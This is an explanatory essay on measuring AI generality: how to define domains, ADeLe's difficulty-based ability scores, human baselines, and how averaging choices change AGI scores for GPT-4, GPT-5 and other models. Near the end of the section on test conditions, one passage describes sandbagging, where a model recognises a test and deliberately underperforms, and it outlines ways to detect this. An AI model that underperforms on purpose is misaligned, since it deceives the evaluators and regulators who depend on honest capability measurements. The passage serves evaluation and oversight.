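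*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* keeps the 17 untested activities on its list. This seems right for a generality score too. If evaluators delete every domain that lacks a test, the stated range shrinks to what is convenient to test, and the score no longer shows that anything is missing.

### Grouping tasks by results

Evaluators can also apply factor analysis to models, using models in place of human test-takers. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each task, then group the tasks whose scores rise and fall together across models.

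In the earlier example, invented Model A beats invented Model B on arithmetic, algebra and geometry, and Model B beats Model A on translating, summarising and naming objects in photographs. Going by these results alone, there are two domains instead of three, because the vision scores follow the same pattern as the language scores. If we add a text-only model that scores 0.8 on both language tasks and 0 on photographs, the patterns differ and vision becomes a separate domain, even though the tasks are the same.

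Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, did this with 60 language models and 44 tasks. After putting all the tasks on a common scale, they modelled each score as

score(i, j) = Σ θ(i, c) · λ(j, c) + ε(i, j)

θ(i, c) is how strong model i is on factor c, and λ(j, c), the "loading", is how strongly task j depends on that factor. The sum runs over all factors, and ε(i, j) is the part specific to the task. The method fits a small number of factors to reproduce the correlations between tasks. Maimon and colleagues settled on eight, including general language understanding, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. They used language models to suggest a name for each factor from the tasks with the highest loadings on it.

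Some of the groups are surprising. Two tests from the same suite, one on spotting paraphrases and one on whether a sentence answers a question, load on different factors. A summarising test and a mathematics test share a factor, which Maimon and colleagues attribute to the exactness both require. The method also shows that two tests of whether a review is positive or negative add little information, because their results are highly predictable from the other tasks.

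Exam questions can also group differently from their subject labels. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) analyses 72 models' answers to 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The four main factors appear to be kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation and recall of specialist facts, and questions within a subject like physics differ a lot in which factors they load on. The paper treats these interpretations as descriptive because a language model proposed the factor labels and researchers then revised them.

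The method can also pick up accidents of test design. In the same paper, it sorted a set of simple deduction puzzles into three groups that matched the correct answers. In a typical puzzle, the model must work out what Emily is afraid of, given that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. The models differed partly in which animal they tended to name, which is not a useful basis for defining domains.

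Choosing the number of domains is also difficult. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study led by Burnell that used three factors for 29 models, with a statistical fit below the usual standard in social science. It also describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor common to every benchmark explained 65.6% of the variance. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, a standard check on the number of factors indicated only one. Taken literally, that result supports a single domain. A likely reason is that larger models tend to be better at almost everything. In the 2023 study, the factor that explained the most variance had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

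Data-driven grouping doesn't assume that machines are organised like people. But like factor analysis of people, it can't find a domain that nobody has tested, or one where every score is the same. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage in *A Definition of AGI*. If every model in an analysis did the same, the analysis would miss that domain, even though long-term memory storage is one of the largest differences between these models and people.

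### Why a list of abilities is not a partition

A partition covers everything without overlap. Official job classifications cover every job by including catch-all categories such as "Cooks, All Other". Patwardhan and colleagues dropped 70 of these categories. That was reasonable for building a test, but the remaining occupations no longer cover all jobs.

Overlap is harder to avoid when domains are abilities than when they are types of task, because one task can require several abilities. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that complex tasks rarely use only one. Advanced mathematics, for example, also needs reasoning, and following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory. Burnell and colleagues deliberately include two domains, problem solving and social cognition, that draw on their other eight.

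As a result, one weakness can lower several domain scores. GPT-4's imprecise working memory lowered its score for working memory and also for reading and writing, where it limited how well the model could proofread.

One way to handle tasks that span several domains is to sort tests instead of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* puts tests of inferring what other people believe under reasoning, although they also require general knowledge. Each test then belongs to one domain, so the scores can be added up. But someone has to decide where to put each test that draws on several domains, and this method divides up only the chosen tests, not the tasks a user might set.

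Evaluators can also look for tests that isolate one ability, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. This is difficult because AI systems can often use one ability in place of another. A chatbot with no lasting memory can "recall" yesterday's conversation if its software includes the transcript in its input. If a system can search the internet, a test of historical knowledge measures how well it searches.

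A third option is to record every ability a task needs instead of assigning the task to a single domain. Burden and colleagues do this, as do Wang and colleagues, who let one benchmark example count towards getting information, coordinating with others and analysing data. This describes the tasks more accurately, but the scores for different abilities then share some evidence. Averaging them as if they were separate counts some successes and failures more than once.

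### Choosing a partition

The choice of domains should depend on what the score is for. Occupations suit a labour ministry that wants to know which jobs a model could affect, while abilities are more useful to a researcher trying to find out why a model fails. *A Definition of AGI* says that its score doesn't directly predict automation, and Burnell and colleagues say that their tests are no substitute for trying a system on the work it will do.

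*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly released language model, groups benchmarks to suit a particular purpose. Its developers wanted to see how changes in training data affected broad skills. They used about 23,000 scores from 70 other models to group benchmarks that ranked models similarly. They chose the number of groups by hand and moved a few benchmarks so that each group had a single format. Three of the six resulting groups cover mathematics and code. This grouping suits a team deciding what data to add, but it would be an odd summary of everything a model can do.

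Domains that count equally should also be similar in breadth. GDPval has 30 tasks for concierges, who earn $1.8 billion a year in total, and 30 for general and operations managers, who earn $477 billion. *A Definition of AGI* gives speed with a mouse pointer as much weight as planning. Breadth has no natural unit, so evaluators must choose one, such as total pay, hours worked or the number of distinct tasks. If they publish that choice, readers can at least see when one domain is hundreds of times larger than another.

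A model's developer should not decide how to group the tasks used to score it. A company whose model is strong in mathematics could raise its score by splitting mathematics into several domains. There is no sign that OpenAI did anything like this with GDPval, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the initial results, but readers shouldn't have to rely on a company's restraint. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit the tasks and results, and the same auditor could check the domains. It would also help to settle the domains before anyone tests the models.

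Data-driven groups don't automatically solve this problem, because they depend on which models are included. A developer that supplied many similar models could change which tasks appear to belong together. Evaluators can check for this by repeating the grouping with each developer's models left out in turn.

Finally, domains should stay the same long enough for scores from different years to be comparable. Maimon and colleagues tested their eight factors by removing 30% of the models at random, and the factors rotated by less than 14 degrees, where 0 would mean no change and 90 no relation. Removing one task rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees. These results are reassuring, but they cover only one collection of today's models. A new generation with different strengths would be a harder test.

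Lists from outside AI also change. The information sector, which includes GDPval's editors and journalists, contributed 5.4% of US GDP when Patwardhan and colleagues chose the benchmark's sectors. If that share fell below the 5% cutoff, GDPval would lose five occupations even if the models and the work stayed the same.

A fixed list of domains drawn from jobs or human abilities therefore seems a better starting point than groups that have to be recalculated for each new set of models. Data-driven methods are still useful for finding domains that duplicate each other or that should be split. If evaluators store the score for every question, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends, they can revise the list later and keep old results comparable by recalculating earlier models' profiles with the new domains.

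## Scoring competence within a domain

Model A, the invented model from the earlier table, scored 0.9 on every mathematics task and 0.5 on both language tasks. It may be better at mathematics than at language, or the mathematics questions may have been easier. Evaluators can compare or combine scores from different domains only if a given score means roughly the same thing in each.

### Why percentages are hard to compare

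A model's share of correct answers depends on the questions as well as the model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. That score doesn't help predict whether the model will solve a particular AIME question, even a very easy or very hard one. It is also a poor guide to the model's results on other mathematics tests.

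Guessing also distorts percentage scores. Suppose a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest at random. If it scores 55%, it knew 10% of the answers if each question had two options, but 50% if each had ten.

Equal gains in percentage points can also remove different shares of a model's errors. A model that goes from 30% to 40% eliminates one in seven of its errors, while one that goes from 90% to 100% eliminates all of them. Burden and colleagues therefore warn against comparing models by how many points they gain over a baseline.

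Test designers can make a question harder without requiring more ability. Zhou and colleagues describe putting ten simple additions into one question and giving credit only if every answer is right. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time would pass about 60% of such questions, assuming its errors are independent.

### How ADeLe scores an ability

Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), scores a model by the difficulty it can handle instead of by its percentage of correct answers. A demand level is how much of a given ability a task instance requires, on a fixed scale from 0 (none) to 5 (very high or above).

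Each of the 18 scales has a rubric that describes every level and gives three examples of each. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and attention. Five cover knowledge, with levels that correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. The last two are "volume", which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer the question, and "atypicality", which reflects how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks. A separate figure measures how hard the answer is to guess.

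One question can have very different levels on different scales. In a well-known psychology puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the question might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Rating thousands of questions on 18 scales would take people a very long time, so Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the rubrics. It rated 16,108 task instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing about 290,000 ratings.

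The evaluator then gives the questions to the model being tested and scores it on one scale at a time. A model might fail a simple sum because the numbers are hard to find in a long contract, and that failure is weak evidence about its arithmetic. When scoring a scale such as quantitative reasoning, ADeLe therefore discards every question that has a higher level on any other scale.

The last step is to plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a difficulty curve, which is S-shaped and falls as the questions get harder:

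success rate at level l = 1 / (1 + e^(k(l − a)))

Here k is the steepness of the curve, and a, the model's ability score, is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues instead calculate the score as the area under the curve, which gives almost the same number when the success rate starts near 100%.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to score a model's quantitative reasoning and has 590 questions that require some of it. The numbers below are invented.

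| Level of quantitative reasoning | Questions | Left after discarding | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 25 | 24 | 96% |
| 2 | 150 | 50 | 44 | 88% |
| 3 | 150 | 100 | 68 | 68% |
| 4 | 120 | 100 | 38 | 38% |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 8 | 16% |

Most level 1 questions drop out because something else about them, such as the reading, is harder than the sum. No level 5 questions drop out, because no scale goes above 5.

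The success rate falls from 68% at level 3 to 38% at level 4. A straight line between these points crosses 50% at level 3.6, and a curve fitted to all five levels crosses it at about the same level. The model's score for quantitative reasoning is therefore 3.6.

The model solved 182 of the 325 remaining questions, or 56%. If the evaluator added 200 more questions at level 1 and the model again solved 96% of them, its overall percentage would rise to 71%. Its ability score would still be about 3.6, because the success rate at each level would be the same.

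A model that scores 3.6 fails half the tasks at that level, so the score doesn't mean it can be trusted with them. On this curve, the success rate is 90% at about level 1.8. Another model with the same score could have a much steeper curve, making it more reliable on easy tasks and worse on hard ones. An evaluator who cares about reliability should therefore base the score on a success rate higher than 50%, or at least report the curve's steepness.

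### What the study found

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models: six from OpenAI, five from Meta's Llama 3 family and four small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1. Overall accuracy ranged from 10% for OpenAI's Babbage-002 to 84% for its o1. Larger models scored higher on the knowledge scales. Models that reason at length before answering did especially well on logical and quantitative reasoning. They also did especially well on understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested this.

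The ratings also revealed problems with the benchmarks. For example, a set of civil service exam questions intended to test logical reasoning also depended heavily on several other abilities. Some tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish strong models from weak ones.

To check whether the demand levels were useful, Zhou and colleagues tried to predict which questions each model would get right. For each model, they trained a simple statistical classifier on the 18 demand levels and the guessing figure. They compared it with a classifier that used numerical representations of each question's words, and with a Llama model trained on the questions' full text.

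The table shows AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Trained Llama model | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
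| Questions from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Demand levels have the clearest advantage on unseen benchmarks, which matter most for predicting how a model will handle unfamiliar work. But predictions on those benchmarks were worse for some of the strongest models, scoring 0.71 for o1 compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions mainly to gaps in the range of questions, including a shortage of very hard ones.

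Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* describes the system as about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and a large Llama model, including on unfamiliar tasks. The closest figure in the study is GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the share of correct predictions.

The study appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026 (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026). In the supplement to that version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report that a classifier could predict success fairly well from three features: volume, atypicality and how hard the answer is to guess. None of these is an ability, so good predictions are only partial evidence that the other 16 scales measure what their names suggest.

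### Where ADeLe is weak

ADeLe relies on language models at almost every stage. GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the 15 models tested. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the answers. GPT-4o also flagged faulty questions for removal, including ones whose official answers it considered wrong. When a person checked 50 of those, they agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and were unsure about the rest.

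Some evidence suggests that the ratings are sound. Five of the study's authors rated a sample of 900 question-and-scale pairs, with three people rating each pair, and then settled their larger differences through discussion. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86, and the raters' agreement with each other before the discussion averaged 0.83. However, the raters had helped develop the method, and some questions were beyond their expertise. Independent specialists would be a better check, especially at levels 4 and 5.

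The scale also stops too low for the strongest models. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, analyses ADeLe scores for 21 models and finds that at least one model has passed level 5 in every group of scales. No question has a rating above 5, so scores above 5 come from extending the curve beyond the data. To fit the curve, Zhou and colleagues assume that every model's success rate falls to zero at level 20, and they give this assumption as much weight as all the real results together. The assumption has little effect on the score of a model that fails most level 4 questions, but it largely determines the score of a model that passes most level 5 questions.

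This is a serious problem for ranking the strongest models, but less so for deciding whether a model is competent. If the competence threshold is level 4, a model that solves most questions at level 5 passes, whether its exact score is 6 or 8.

The rule for discarding questions can also be unfair to uneven models. The Policy Lab's post describes a model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, but only 1 in natural sciences. Its weakness in natural sciences would probably make it fail a question that requires level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences. But ADeLe would count the failure against its formal science score, because that is the question's highest demand. The rule also treats a question at level 5 on one scale the same as a question at level 5 on all of them, although the second is probably much harder.

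### Choosing a human yardstick

An evaluator needs a competence threshold to judge whether a model with an ability score of 3.6 is competent. Many evaluators base this threshold on what people can do.

How a model compares with humans depends heavily on which people are chosen for the comparison. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, note that specialists average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, while leading models score 85% to 88%. Most adults would presumably do far worse than the specialists. A model could therefore far outscore the average adult and still be unable to replace a chemist.

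An average adult is a sensible standard for everyday tasks, and an expert is a better one for professional work. An educated adult falls in between, but evaluators have to say how educated. Burden and colleagues suggest that people with technical training may be the right comparison for scientific reasoning, and a broader sample for general language comprehension. Those choices make sense within each domain, but they make scores harder to compare across domains. A model at the median in both would match a typical technically trained person in scientific reasoning but a typical member of the public in language comprehension. For a generality score, it seems better to use one population throughout and report comparisons with experts separately.

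The spread of human scores matters as well as the average. Burden and colleagues compare two tests on which people average 50%. Everyone scores 50% on the first, while scores on the second are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A model that scores 60% beats everyone on the first test but only 60% of people on the second. Evaluators should report the percentage of people a model outperforms, which requires individual scores.

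### Measuring very rare abilities

Zhou and colleagues tried to make their 18 scales comparable by linking each level to the share of people who could solve a question at that level. As a rule of thumb, a random group of 1,000 people should have a 95% chance of including at least one who can solve a level 3 question, which means about 3 people in 1,000 can solve it. At level 5, about 3 in 100,000 can. They based the levels on judgement and education statistics, without testing people on the questions.

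Burden and colleagues recommend testing people to check the levels, but acknowledge that this is impractical for the highest levels. Suppose one person in 100,000 can solve a question. If an evaluator tested 100,000 random people, there would still be a 37% chance that none could solve it. The evaluator would need to test about 300,000 people for a 95% chance of finding at least one solver, and one solver would give only a rough estimate of how many people can solve the question.

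They think that a few dozen people per question would be enough at levels where one person in 10 or one in 100 succeeds. This seems optimistic for the one-in-100 level. If one person in 100 can solve a question, a group of 50 has a 61% chance of including nobody who can, so evaluators would have to combine results from many questions at the same level.

Burden and colleagues suggest estimating the share of people who would succeed at higher levels by measuring success on questions of medium difficulty and extending the curve. Small errors in the slope then produce large errors in the estimates. Suppose 10% of people succeed at level 2. If the share falls tenfold with each level, one person in 10,000 will succeed at level 5, compared with one in 1,250 if it falls fivefold. Evaluators could also recruit experts for the hardest questions, which can show that somebody is able to solve them but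 not how rare such people are.

Romero and colleagues tried to estimate success rates for the whole world population. They took questions from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, and rated them with ADeLe's rubrics. They then gave language models each question, along with a description of the people who had answered it and those people's success rate, and asked them to estimate the success rate for the world population.

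Nobody knows the true world figures, so Romero and colleagues checked the method on smaller populations. They gave the language models one group's results, such as those of younger participants, and asked for the success rate of everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning tests called ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for using the group's own rate. On TIMSS, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated less with the true rates (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the groups' own rates did (about 0.83). Romero and colleagues also found larger errors for groups that were culturally more distant.

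The estimates nevertheless cast doubt on the assumption that each level is ten times rarer than the one below. The estimated share of people who succeed falls by a factor of about 32 per level for volume, 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge, and hardly falls at all for verbal comprehension. A 4 in comprehension may therefore be much less impressive than a 4 in attention, even though the scales are supposed to be comparable. These factors are uncertain because they depend on the language models' estimates and on a small number of hard questions.

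The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab considers the world estimates too fragile to use. It instead takes 183 TIMSS questions for students aged 13 to 14 and defines an imaginary student who solves every question that at least 20% of real students got right and fails the rest. This is roughly a student in the top fifth. Leading models overtook this student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on every ability where the comparison was possible. Real students are less consistent than the imaginary one, but the comparison is based on measured success rates.

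### What to fix before testing

The same model can get different scores on the same questions under different test conditions. If testers choose the conditions after seeing the results, they can pick ones that favour a particular model.

A model's input and output formats, or modalities, limit which tests make sense. Burden and colleagues recommend testing a model in the formats its developers designed it for, so a speech model would hear a reasoning question that a text model would read. They count a model that handles several formats as competent in a domain if it is competent in any one of them. This is reasonable for a domain like reasoning, but it could hide that a model reasons well in text and badly in speech. Testers should decide in advance which formats to test and whether to count the best result or require the model to pass in all of them.

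Tools can matter even more. A calculator can make up for weak arithmetic. Scaffolding, the software that guides a model through a task, can have it draft several answers and choose the best. Burden and colleagues want testers to specify these additions beforehand and give every model the same ones. Running the test with and without tools would also show how much of the score comes from the model itself.

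Testers should also limit time, computing power and the number of attempts. Zhou and colleagues allowed reasoning models up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of text) per answer and other models 2,000, and they ran o1 at its "low" reasoning setting. These choices are defensible because the models work differently, but o1 might have scored higher at another setting. Nobody should help the model during the test unless the test measures how well people and the model work together.

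Small changes in a question's wording can change a model's answer. ADeLe would normally give the original and reworded questions the same demand levels, so its ratings can't explain the difference. Testers can write several versions of each prompt in advance, use all of them, and report the average and range of the scores. Romero and colleagues used 27 versions of each prompt when they asked language models to estimate human success rates.

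Leaked questions are harder to deal with. If a model saw the answers during training, its score partly reflects memory. ADeLe's atypicality scale estimates how likely a question is to have appeared elsewhere, but it can't show whether a particular model trained on it. ADeLe's questions come from public benchmarks, so newer models may well have seen them. Burden and colleagues recommend updating test sets regularly, and ADeLe makes this easier because testers can replace old questions with new ones at the same demand levels.

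Burden and colleagues also want testers to publish their datasets, which would make leaks more likely. Testers could compromise by publishing the method and some sample questions, and releasing the rest only once they are no longer in use. Before testing, they should decide how much better a model has to do on public questions than on equally difficult private ones for them to discard the public results.

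Some models may also deliberately perform worse than they can, which researchers call sandbagging. Burden and colleagues propose using ADeLe to help decide which models the EU AI Act covers, so a developer might want a low score to avoid legal duties. They recommend controlled test environments with restricted access. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model to fail particular questions, but it wouldn't stop a model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms.

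Testers can look for suspicious patterns, such as a model that fails more questions at level 2 than at level 4. They need to check the success rate at each level, because ADeLe's fitted curve always falls as difficulty rises and would hide the pattern. This check would miss a model that failed only the harder questions, because its curve would look normal and its score would simply be lower. Testers should therefore agree with the developer beforehand that they may repeat the test with disguised questions, and say which score will count if the results differ.

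## Combining domain scores into one number

Model A scores 0.9 in mathematics, 0.5 in language and 0.4 in vision. Model B scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. Model A is better at mathematics and Model B is better at the other two, so their ranking depends on how far the aggregation function lets Model A's mathematics score make up for its lower scores.

### Three means and what they assume

For n domains with scores s₁ to sₙ, the three common means are

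arithmetic mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

geometric mean = (s₁ · s₂ · … · sₙ)^(1/n)

harmonic mean = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

Each way of combining domain scores suits a different use of the model. The arithmetic mean suits a user whose tasks arrive one at a time and come equally often from every domain, because it equals the share of those tasks the model gets right. A gain of 0.1 in one domain offsets a loss of 0.1 in any other, however weak the other already is.

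The geometric mean suits a job that requires success in every domain, such as reading a chart, calculating with its figures and writing up the result. If the successes are independent, Model A's chance of getting all three right is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18%, and Model B's is 25%. A model's geometric mean is the score that would give the same chance if the model had that score in every domain. Doubling one domain's score makes up for halving another's, but a zero in any domain makes the geometric mean zero.

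The harmonic mean suits a model that retries each task until it succeeds. On average, Model A needs 1.11 attempts for a mathematics task, 2 for a language task and 2.5 for a vision task. One success in each domain therefore takes 5.61 attempts, and the harmonic mean is 3 divided by 5.61, or 0.535. Most of the attempts go to the weak domains, so strength elsewhere helps even less than it does with the geometric mean.

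| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.600 | 0.565 | 0.535 |
| Model B | 0.633 | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Model A with mathematics raised to 1 | 0.633 | 0.585 | 0.545 |
| Model A with vision raised to 0.5 | 0.633 | 0.608 | 0.587 |

Model B leads on all three means, and its lead is roughly three times as large on the harmonic mean as on the arithmetic mean. Either improvement would bring Model A level with Model B on the arithmetic mean but not on the other two, where the gain in vision would help more.

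All three means belong to one family, the generalised mean:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

An exponent of p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but the result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest domain score, which is 0.4 for Model A and 0.6 for Model B.

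The exponent also determines how much a small gain in each domain raises the combined score. The increase is proportional to the domain's score raised to the power p − 1. For Model A, a small gain in vision adds as much as the same gain in mathematics at p = 1, 2.25 times as much at p = 0 and about five times as much at p = −1. When p is above 1, gains in strong domains add more than gains in weak ones. At p = 2, Model A overtakes Model B, with a combined score of 0.638 compared with 0.635.

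The choice of mean matters more when a model's scores are more uneven across domains. On the four domains that Burden and colleagues test, the different means give nearly the same result.

### Whether the scores share a scale

Averaging also assumes that a 0.1 difference in score means the same difference in ability in every domain. Reynolds (2026) calls this commensurability in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* and distinguishes it from compensability, which is whether strength in one domain may offset weakness in another.

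Suppose an evaluator adopts a stricter marking scheme for vision that halves every model's score there. Model A's profile becomes 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and Model B's becomes 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. Their arithmetic means are now equal, at 0.533, although neither model has changed. Model B's geometric mean is still 12% higher than Model A's, because halving every model's score in one domain multiplies all their geometric means by the same factor.

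With the geometric mean, multiplying every model's score in a domain by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, which is an advantage. Subtracting from the scores can change it, however, and some adjustments, such as correcting for lucky guesses, subtract as well as multiply.

### Counting competent domains

A counting rule ignores how far a model is above or below the competence threshold:

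share of competent domains = (number of domains where s ≥ t) / n

where t is the threshold. A score just below t counts the same as zero, and anything above it earns nothing extra. Passing one domain can still make up for failing another, unless the evaluator requires a pass in all of them.

| Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.60 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.65 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
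| 0.75 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

When the threshold rises from 0.60 to 0.65, Model B goes from being competent in every domain to being competent in one, the same number as Model A. At 0.75, Model A is competent in more domains than Model B. A count of competent domains is easy to explain, but it can change abruptly when several scores are close together.

Chance can have the same effect as moving the threshold. If a domain has 200 questions, a model that succeeds 60% of the time will typically score three or four points above or below 60%. Model B would therefore miss a 0.60 threshold in vision on nearly half of such tests. Evaluators can show how fragile a count is by reporting it at several thresholds.

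### The AGI scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, takes the arithmetic mean of its ten domain scores, so each domain counts for 10% of the total. The equal weights are meant to prioritize breadth. The table shows the share of each domain's marks that two OpenAI models earned.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
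| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained. Three domains didn't move at all.

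The paper acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage would lower GPT-5's total to 52%, and doubling the weight of mathematics would raise it to 61%. Both changes are modest compared with the effect of choosing a different type of mean.

Each domain score is a sum of smaller scores, so strengths can offset weaknesses within a domain as well as between domains. GPT-5 scored 60% for auditory processing by getting full marks for transcribing speech, two of the three marks for voice, and none for distinguishing speech sounds, keeping rhythm or judging music.

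Equal weights are common elsewhere too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives equal weight to agents, programming, scientific reasoning and a general category. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led that version with 50 points, while the best score in the previous version was 73. Artificial Analysis had replaced three tests, so the drop doesn't mean models got worse.

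The AGI totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd makes an informed guess that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran in software that lets it work as an agent. Todd doubts that it would reach 100% in every domain.

In October 2025, Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% on the same scale by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*). Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps, but think long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough.

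### A stricter score for the same models

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an arithmetic mean lets a model appear general while it fails completely at something essential. The paper doesn't pick another single mean. It calculates the generalised mean for every exponent from −1 to 1 and averages the results:

coherence score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

The combined score is half the area under the curve of M(p). A model with the same score in every domain has a flat curve and a combined score equal to that domain score, while the curve of a model with uneven scores drops as p falls.

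| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (arithmetic) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| p = 0 (geometric) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| p = −1 (harmonic) | 0% | 0% |
| **Coherence score** | **7%** | **24%** |

Fourati's 58% for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total in *A Definition of AGI*. The much larger gap between 58% and 24% comes almost entirely from GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage. If any domain score is zero, the generalised mean is zero at every exponent of 0 or below, so half of the range of exponents adds nothing to the 24% score.

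The geometric mean (p = 0) is zero if any score is zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, apparently one millionth of full marks. With the ten domain scores in the earlier table, replacing the zero with 1% would give 39%, and using one billionth would give 8%. No test can distinguish a millionth from a billionth, so the geometric mean of a profile with a zero has little meaning. The coherence score depends less on this choice and would still be about 22% with a true zero.

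The coherence score is very sensitive to whether the model has any long-term memory. Fourati reports that the score would rise substantially for a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scored 30% for long-term memory storage and was otherwise the same. Based on GPT-5's published domain scores, this change would raise the arithmetic mean from 57% to 60% and the coherence score from 24% to about 54%. A model with perfect scores in nine domains and a zero in the tenth would get a coherence score of only about 38%.

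Fourati also applied the method to 17 benchmark results that Google DeepMind published in late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro got the highest coherence score, 67%, not far below its arithmetic mean of 72%. None of its results was close to zero.

In the same 17 results, the choice of mean reverses the ranking of two models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% against 56.5%) but a lower harmonic mean (10.8% against 16.8%). Its harmonic mean is lower because of two tests. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find things on a computer screen, while Claude scored 36.2%. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%.

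The harmonic mean depends on one divided by each score, so the 0.6-point gap on the mathematics test affects it more than the gap of almost 33 points on the screen test. A 0.6-point gap could easily be due to chance. Any rule that gives most weight to the lowest scores also gives most weight to errors in measuring them.

### Whether one zero should count so much

The case for a strict mean is that abilities depend on one another. Fourati argues that reasoning needs working memory, that learning needs lasting memory, and that the weakest component often limits an engineered system. *A Definition of AGI* makes a similar comparison with an engine and gives the example of a system that scores 90% overall but can't store anything new. Khoja and Hiscott describe a system as arguably only as strong as its weakest link, which is somewhat at odds with adding up the domain scores.

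There is some direct evidence that domain scores depend on each other. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of visual patterns, when they get the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. Poor vision apparently lowered their reasoning scores on the image version.

But if weak vision lowers the reasoning score, the arithmetic mean already reflects part of that dependence, and a strict mean counts it again. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics and writing show that those tests don't need long-term memory storage. The strict mean is easier to defend for work that none of the ten domains tests directly, such as running a project for three months. A model that forgets everything between sessions might fail at that however good it is at mathematics.

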